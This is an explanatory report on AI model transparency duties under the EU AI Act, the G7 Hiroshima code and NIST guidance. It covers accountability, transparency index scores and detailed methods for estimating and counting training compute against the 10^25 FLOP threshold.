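# Compute and Model Transparency Duties and Cross-Border AI Accountability

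## Background: AI models, training compute and the three frameworks

AI transparency duties are rules under which developers disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, what data they trained it on, what it can do and what risks it carries. The European Union's AI Act legally requires such disclosure from companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have published voluntary guidance on much the same subjects.

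### Models and how developers train them

A model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. It takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as the next word of an answer. Developers start with random parameter values and run a training procedure that adjusts them automatically. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and the procedure measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters (European Commission, *Article 3*).

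Language models are trained mostly on text, which software first splits into tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of web pages, books and computer code. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and then usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score from a person or an automatic check determines how its parameters change. These later stages once used little compute compared with pre-training, but they can now use a lot for models that work through long chains of reasoning. A compute figure or data summary that covers only pre-training may therefore leave out a substantial part of what went into the model.

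Pre-training on such broad material lets one model translate a contract, write a program and answer a question about medication. The AI Act calls this a general-purpose AI model, which it defines as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model also counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU.

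The Act distinguishes a model from the AI system around it. A chatbot, for example, is a system that includes an interface, instructions, filters and the model, which is the component that generates the answers. The disclosure duties for general-purpose models apply to that component.

### Training compute

Training consists of arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which computers store as digits with an exponent, much like scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It differs from operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. Actual training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting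 for data or for one another.

Training compute came to stand for a model's scale, rather than the number of parameters, because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The number of parameters alone can mislead, since a large model trained on little data may be weaker than a smaller one trained on a lot. Compute rises with both because every token has to pass through the model's parameters. Experiments from about 2020 onwards also showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers raise compute, if they spread it sensibly between more parameters and more data. Compute is also practical for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

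In the EU, a company's duties depend partly on training compute. The European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) restate the Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk and so falls under extra duties. They also treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose, and describe that figure as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

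Training compute is still only a proxy for a model's ability, because better training methods produce more ability from the same amount of arithmetic. A model can also do better on a hard problem by computing for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. The Act partly allows for these limits. Its recital on compute, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the measure to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary.

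### Accountability and the four audiences

A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Disclosure provides all or part of that explanation. Whether questioning, judgment and consequences follow depends largely on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

The public is the largest audience for what developers disclose, but it has the least power. Journalists, academics, ordinary users and writers whose books may be in the training data can read what a developer publishes and compare it with what others publish, but they generally cannot demand more. Regulators can, and under the AI Act the regulator for general-purpose models is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own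 name. The provider must keep a technical file on the model and hand it over on request. National authorities that need information from the file ask the AI Office to obtain it.

Downstream providers are companies that build another firm's model into their own products, such as a software company that sells a note-taking tool to hospitals. They need to know where the model fails, partly to meet their own legal duties, so the AI Act obliges the model's provider to give them documentation without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel through which, since August 2026, they have also been able to report suspected infringements by the model's provider.

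Independent evaluators, such as university laboratories, testing companies and government institutes, need to run a model to check its developer's statements, because documents alone are not enough. The EU arrangements provide less for this need. The Commission can evaluate models itself, and on 20 July 2026 it adopted procedural rules for doing so. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), these rules cover access through APIs, which let outside software send queries to a model. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and can alert the Commission to a model that may carry systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ lists the recipients of information as the AI Office, downstream providers and the public, so an evaluator who works for neither the AI Office nor a downstream provider has no entitlement to documents beyond those available to the public.

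Training compute shows how much the choice of audience matters. The European Commission lists computational resources among the contents of the technical file, but not among those of the documentation for downstream providers. Of the four audiences, therefore, only the regulator can obtain the figure under the Act, unless the developer chooses to publish it.

### The three frameworks

**The EU AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, was adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers much more than general-purpose models, but its rules for those models apply to any provider that offers one in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU, such as a company in California or Hangzhou, must normally appoint a representative in the Union first. The rules are binding, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026)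 puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, including the technical file, if they meet certain conditions and the model does not carry systemic risk. Providers can follow the voluntary EU Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's guidelines set out how it interprets the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

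**The Hiroshima code** is a voluntary code of conduct that G7 leaders issued on 30 October 2023 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). It is meant for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, but companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. The code lists eleven actions (archive copy in AGORA, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). One is to publish transparency reports on significant new releases, with details of safety evaluations and known limitations. None involves reporting training compute. Each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, launched a questionnaire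 based on the actions. It drew 25 reports in its first round (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

**NIST's frameworks** come from an agency of the US Department of Commerce that writes standards and guidance. The best known, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary and is meant to help organisations manage the risks of AI systems that they design, develop, deploy or evaluate. NIST developed it with private companies and public bodies and is now revising it, in part because the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from July 2026, deals more directly with disclosure. It lists fields that developers should or could fill in when they document a model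 or a dataset for the public. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and intends to propose the eventual text to private standards bodies, which may well change it.

| | EU AI Act | Hiroshima code | NIST frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Addressed to | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever based | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | Organisations that build, use or evaluate AI |
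| Audience for disclosures | AI Office, downstream providers and the public, with different documents for each | Mainly the public; also governments and other developers | The organisation itself (2023 framework); the public (2026 draft) |
| Training compute | Required in the technical file, which the AI Office can request | Not requested | No duty to disclose it |

### The EU timetable and the 2026 amendments

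The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, took effect only on 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the Code of Practice, and promised not to treat them as having broken their commitments merely because they had not yet carried out all of them. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that went on sale in 2024 and is still in wide use can therefore lawfully lack a public summary of its training data in December 2026.

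The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the Commission's powers over their providers or the three dates above. Its main delay is to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as recruitment or border control and those that act as safety components in regulated products. Most of these rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which gives the amended text, still has the 2027 deadline for older models.

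The amendments changed only one paragraph in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the one on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by an implementing act, a formal legal measure, and must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. This makes little practical difference, because the preamble to the amendments describes the codes as having limited legal effect, and providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

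Two changes elsewhere matter more. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. A firm that trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it will usually deal with one supervisor for both. The amendments also require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, without naming a figure, and this may be the harder change to carry out. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 31 July 2026) reported a new enforcement team of 38 people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain had recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

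### Models from a few countries, users in nearly all

That small team must supervise companies across the world, and most of the largest are outside Europe. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the developers of models with systemic risk as "a handful of companies". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) singles out three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for their tense relations with Brussels. Their models reach users in nearly every country through websites, phones and other firms' products.

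The EU has power over these companies because a provider that wants European customers must accept European duties, and a fine based on worldwide turnover can hurt even a company with few assets in Europe. But when the AI Office inspects the maker of an AI system it supervises, the 2026 amendments let its officials enter business premises only in the Union, and the engineers and training records may be in California. Countries outside the EU cannot use the Act's powers, and neither the Hiroshima code nor NIST's guidance gives them any. If a model harms someone in a country with no comparable law, people and authorities there must rely on what the developer has published, or on what a foreign regulator has learned and is willing and legally able to share.

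## How disclosure can make developers answerable

### From publication to consequence

A disclosure changes what a developer does only if other people act on it. The information must reach someone with the skill to read it, who then compares it with a standard, such as a legal threshold, or with an earlier promise. That person must ask the developer about any discrepancy, and the result must be a fine, a lost sale, bad publicity or a change of practice. If any of these steps fails, the developer can usually carry on as before.

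The later steps match the background section's definition of accountability, which follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens calls whoever receives the account a forum, which may be a parliament, a court or a journalist. He treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability rather than an instance of it, because information can be open to everyone without any forum examining it.

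He requires that consequences be possible, but not that anyone actually impose them, and he counts informal ones such as damage to an official's reputation. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, ombudsmen and audit offices can often only expose a failing, and parliament then puts pressure on the people responsible. Academics and journalists who study AI companies are in a similar position because they depend on regulators or customers to act on what they find.

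Bovens also requires an obligation, so an actor that is free to give any account it likes is not accountable in his sense. A provider that must answer the AI Office clearly meets this test. A company that reports under the Hiroshima code is a borderline case. Bovens accepts self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit, but nobody can make the company answer a follow-up question.

According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gave none of the leading AI companies more than a C+. Its evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. They could make that comparison because the earlier commitments were on record. The review drew some publicity, but the institute has no power to demand an explanation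 or impose a penalty.

Customers can also reward or penalize developers through what they buy. If hospitals prefer models whose developers describe their training data, developers have a commercial reason to describe it, and perhaps to choose it more carefully. For this to work, buyers need the information when they are choosing, in a form that lets them compare suppliers. Intermediaries can help. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, turns the documents that developers publish with their models into trading cards, so that readers can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting.

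### Whose question a disclosure answers

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Their criticism applies to much AI disclosure, which often consists of facts about a model published with no particular reader or decision in mind.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, propose treating transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job applicant, recruiter or auditor. People in each role have legitimate questions, which arise from their rights and responsibilities. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that the information in the system can settle those questions.

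A decision process can be modelled as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it. A question about the process can go unanswered because the information does not exist or because the process did not use it. The information may also be split between the developer and the organisation that uses the system, with nothing to connect the two parts. Or it may exist in full where the person asking cannot access it.

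The method was tried on an AI recruitment tool before a municipality put it into use. An applicant who asks why she did not get the job is asking about selection criteria, competing candidates and human decisions as well as software, so even a complete and accurate description of the model would not settle her question. The method also does not cover whether she would understand the answer, so answerability in this sense is necessary for useful transparency but not sufficient.

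### What each item lets an outsider do

The same test, applied to the items that developers most often have to disclose, gives quite different results for each.

| Item | What an outsider can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | See whether a model crosses a legal threshold; compare the scale of successive models; make a rough estimate of cost | What the model can do, and whether it is safe |
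| Data sources | Find out whether a developer used a particular website, collection or group of users' conversations; raise copyright or privacy questions | Usually, whether one particular book or person's data is in the training set |
| Architecture and size | Estimate the hardware, money and energy needed to run the model; check whether the compute figure is plausible | How the model behaves |
| Evaluation results | Compare models with one another and with the developer's own safety limits; repeat the tests, if the code and prompts are public | How the model performs on the outsider's own task; whether it met the test questions in training |
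| Known risks | Design independent tests; choose safeguards; show later that the developer knew of a hazard | Risks that the developer did not look for; how often harm occurs in use |
| Energy use | Compare suppliers; check a company's climate claims | The total footprint, unless the developer also reports how much people use the model |

Of the items a developer might disclose, training compute varies most in usefulness from reader to reader. A regulator can use it to determine which rules apply, but it is almost useless to a patient or a job applicant. It is more useful when disclosed with the model's size and the amount of training data, because an outsider can use those two figures to make a rough estimate of the compute and check whether all three are consistent.

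Disclosures about training data can be too general to answer the questions people have. Islam and Zaman (2026) note in *What Carries Forward?* that naming a source such as Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, does not reveal which pages a developer selected or how it processed them. A novelist who learns that a developer used Common Crawl has grounds to ask whether her book was included, but she can't tell from the disclosure alone. A list of sources is also of limited use to a buyer who wants to know whether the model will handle Polish tax law, because the mix of languages and subjects in the data matters more for that purpose.

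Evaluation results seem to be the most useful disclosure for a buyer, but they are easy to misread. If the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. A reader can judge this only if the developer also reports how much the training and test data overlap. Lists of known risks help independent testers decide what to test, but a tester who follows the developer's list may miss the risks it leaves out.

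Energy figures depend heavily on the accounting method. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) contrasts two figures that Meta published for training its Llama 3.3 model. Emissions were 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the electricity grids that supplied the power, but effectively zero based on the renewable electricity that Meta bought. Google publishes energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps but leaves out training. Per-prompt figures can be used to compare products measured by the same method, but calculating the total also requires the number of prompts.

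### How much developers make public

The most detailed measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. "Foundation model" is an academic term for roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

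Seven companies wrote their own reports, while the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The scores therefore reflect a company's willingness to engage with the researchers as well as what it ordinarily publishes.

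The average score on the index was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary user to ask what went into it. But having business customers does not guarantee openness, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

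The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, took the rise as evidence that greater transparency was feasible. The later fall is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues made several criteria stricter, kept only nine indicators unchanged and added companies that had not cooperated. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution about the comparison for that reason. In October 2026, it still treated Wan and colleagues' edition as the latest.

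However, part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training had taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave figures for energy and emissions. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 flagship. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed particularly little about compute and data. On average they met 26% of the indicators on compute, 31% of those on how they acquired data and 15% of those on the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Nine companies named the firm that supplied their computing power, a disclosure that does them little harm. Only IBM and Writer gave the compute used in the final training run. The models that outside estimates rank as the most compute-intensive came from the companies that disclosed least about compute.

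Evaluation results were more common but hard to check. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, yet only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. Four published risk evaluations when they released their models. No company adequately reported the overlap between its training and test data.

Releasing a model's weights, the parameter values that let others run it, does not replace documenting it. In a more recent study of models that anyone can download, Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases, with a cut-off in late August 2026. In 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Only two releases met the full criterion for training compute, although others gave partial figures such as processor hours. Meta's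 report on the first Llama model named the data sources and the share drawn from each, but its later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown.

*Silent Updates* (2026) cautions that a low score reflects missing public evidence and does not demonstrate misconduct. This caution applies to all such scores. A low score on compute does not demonstrate a breach of EU law either, since the AI Act does not require providers to publish their compute figures.

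### A German buyer's scorecard

German public bodies rarely choose language models systematically, according to Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned printing company, and have seen authorities rely on media coverage or prefer a model because its developer is German. Their benchmark tests 39 models on administrative tasks such as summarising documents. It also rates each model's transparency, so authorities can weigh quality against openness.

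The transparency matrix has 21 questions. The researchers took 20 from the documentation form in the EU Code of Practice and added one about whether the provider had signed the Code. They gave each answer zero, one or two points based on the provider's website, model cards and technical papers. Two people scored the answers independently. Scores from an automated scorer built on an Anthropic model differed from theirs in 27.4% of cases, and a team member then reviewed those cases.

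The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. That looks much better than the index's result, but the matrix gives points for basic facts such as version, licence and release date, and most of the sampled models have a published size. The average for compute and energy was only 11.5%, and 33 of the 39 models came with no information on training energy. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the AI Act in mind, scored highest with 38.

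Models from signatories of the Code scored 27.6 on average, against 26.3 for the rest, but did worse on compute and energy. This is largely because the Code commits signatories to prepare the information for the AI Office and downstream providers, but only encourages them to consider publishing it.

The benchmark also shows how a missing figure can make it harder for a buyer to compare models. On summarisation, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini scored 0.770 with an estimated 2.12 watt-hours per query, while Mistral Large 3 scored 0.780 with 57.8. An energy-conscious ministry would choose GPT-4o Mini on those numbers. But OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the estimate depends on an assumption built into the software, and Dalerci and colleagues warn that the true value may be very different. The ministry could ask OpenAI for the size before signing a contract, when it has the most leverage.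 Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) points out that without such answers, buyers have to rely more on their own testing and on monitoring after deployment.

### The case against more disclosure

Developers' main objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Google told Wan and colleagues that a FLOP figure, combined with a model's size, architecture and a summary of its data, could reveal Google's approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. The concern is reasonable, particularly when figures that are harmless on their own are combined.

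IBM and Writer both published their compute figures and still sell models, which is some evidence that disclosure need not ruin a developer's business. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million, so each probably had less to lose than a company with a far more expensive frontier model. A better reply is that disclosure can vary in detail and audience. A regulator can receive exact figures in confidence, while the public gets a range or the five largest data sources, which is all that many of the index's indicators require. The drawback is that outsiders must then trust the regulator to use the information it receives.

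The level of detail also matters for security. Google warned that information about data sources could help people poison the data by planting material that corrupts a future model. An exact list of sites and collection dates might well help them, but a general description is much less useful. Anthropic and Google both publish enough about their protections against model theft to earn the indicator for it, and Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

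Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their data, and that fear of liability discourages them from publishing risk results. But for a writer whose work a company used without permission, disclosure is useful partly because it makes a lawsuit possible. The concern about liability is stronger for risk results, because a company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results may expose itself to more claims than one that did not test. Requiring all companies to run and report the same tests would remove much of that disadvantage.

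Finally, companies can satisfy a disclosure rule without telling anyone anything useful. Earlier editions of the index gave credit for broad statements, such as that a language model could do "text generation". The 2025 edition asked for the specific abilities that a company had trained for, and only seven of the 13 companies supplied them. In the German matrix, a question about which types of AI system a model suits went unanswered for 38 of the 39 models, perhaps because developers market them for almost everything. Answering such questions also takes staff time, and one company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy.

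Brännström and colleagues advise starting with what a person in a particular role needs to know. A rule written that way would state who would read each item and what decision it would inform, and would leave out any item without an identifiable reader and decision. It might well ask for less than current forms do, while requiring more precise answers on matters such as the overlap between training and test data.

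## How training compute is counted and reported

Developers usually estimate training compute from a few known quantities instead of counting every operation. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two estimation methods and lists what belongs in the total. The Commission approved the text as a draft on 18 July 2025. The official Slovak text, *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025), gives 19 November 2025 as the date of the adopted version. The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and practice change.

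The July annex defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a provider must use a wider, cumulative count, which includes other work that makes the model more capable before release, such as using a model to generate synthetic training data. A provider close to that threshold therefore cannot rely on the narrower figure it may have used for the 10^23 FLOP test.

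### The two formulas

The hardware-based formula multiplies computing power by time:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is each chip's peak theoretical performance, in FLOP per second.
- U is average utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve.

A developer that uses several types of chip enters a weighted average for H. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

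Utilisation is the hardest of these to estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. The figure has to be the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that it achieves, not the share of time it is busy. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still reach only 40% of its peak, so a developer that entered 95% would get an estimate more than twice as high as it should be.

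The architecture-based approach starts from the model instead of the machines. In general, a developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token, this comes to approximately:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the total number of parameters. D is the total number of training tokens, and a token counts again each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on 164 passes through 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

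The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter requires for each token. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds 4 FLOP because it needs two calculations of similar size. One carries the error back through the model's layers, and the other determines how much each parameter contributed to it. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, the second calculation is not needed for them, so they require about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6.

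This shortcut leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text but is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on sequences of 131,000.

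A footnote in the July text limits the shortcut to models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Taken literally, that condition excludes almost nothing, since one twelfth of even a million-token input is only about 83,000. The input length should instead be compared with the width of the model's layers, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. The width is typically in the thousands, so a developer that trains mainly on very long texts should do the detailed calculation even though its model passes the footnote's test.

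### One model, two calculations

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The company uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform:

10^4 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second

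At that rate, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.03 million seconds, or 35 days.

The two calculations agree because the 35 days were calculated from the first result. A real company would take the running time and utilisation from its logs and get a somewhat different total. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product).

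The Commission asks for less, and a provider may use any method it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is narrower than the average gap Erben and colleagues found, but a developer with its own logs should estimate compute more accurately than researchers who work from published details.

For the hypothetical model, the margin runs from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the 10^25 threshold. The company could report 1.2 × 10^25 in good faith when the true figure is below the threshold. An underestimate matters more to a regulator, and a company could in good faith report 0.8 × 10^25 for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The margin includes the threshold for any reported figure between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, and the annex has no special rule for figures in this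 range.

Few models would fall in such a narrow band by chance, because training compute varies by factors of ten or more. But developers plan the size of their training runs, and a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties could aim just below the threshold.

### What belongs in the total

The Act's recital on cumulative compute names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission decided that a complete list was not feasible because training methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of compute to include and exclude.

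| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Both update the parameters directly |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples that the developer later discards |
| Training weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes | Applies to averaged weights and to existing weights used as a starting point |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data |
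| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Applies even if the parent is the same model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | These guide the main model's training |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
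| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | A technical workaround on the chips |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission reasons that the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If a 200-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best trillion to train its next model, generation would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the next model's total. Counting only the tokens it kept would add 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

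Yet if the company judged the whole batch a failure and discarded it, it could leave out all 4 × 10^24, because failed experiments do not count. Near the threshold, whether a provider treats discarded data as part of a selection or as a failed experiment can therefore determine whether its total crosses the line. A provider could also lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although outsiders could then at least inspect it.

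Erben and colleagues proposed different rules for some of these cases. They argued for excluding reusable synthetic data, whether or not it is public, because it can serve many models, but they acknowledged that the recital suggests including it. For a model assembled from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they argued for counting only 10^25 FLOP, the largest single contribution, because combining models does not raise ability in proportion to their total compute. They conceded that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights, which prevents this but may overstate the model's ability.

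The exclusions are easier to apply with the architecture-based approach, which lets a developer calculate each stage of training separately. Hardware records cover everything the chips did, including evaluations. Erben and colleagues note that developers cannot measure utilisation separately for processes that share a chip. A provider that relies on hardware records must therefore run the excluded work on other machines, estimate and subtract it, or report a higher total.

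### Models that the simple formula does not fit

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but it applies only to dense models. For a mixture of experts, the developer has to count the operations actually performed, which in practice means replacing P with the number of parameters active for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times as much, and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

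Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, because 6 · P · D can leave out most of the compute. Generating the answers that the model learns from can take far more compute than updating its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move about 10^11. A count limited to parameter updates would have captured about 0.2% of the total.

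The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning. However, the answers a model generates for its own training closely resemble non-public synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them almost certainly counts under the general rule. The compute used to train the reward model that scores those answers does not count.

Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They also cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, a shift they say they would not have anticipated a year earlier. At that share, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train would use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the threshold.

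The hardware formula also depends on the number format used in training. Developers can train with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This is reasonable, since a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers with the same FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues. But H must be the chip's peak for the format in use. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the hypothetical company would finish in about 18 days instead of 35. An outsider who knew about the 10,000 chips and the 18 days, but assumed 16-bit numbers, would calculate 6 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly place the model below the threshold.

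The measure has a deeper weakness: it can leave out much of the compute behind a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a larger parent model. Suppose the company uses its 200-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 2 × 10^24, which counts if the data is not public. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent does not count, so the small model's total is less than a quarter of the threshold, although the model may have acquired much of the parent's ability.

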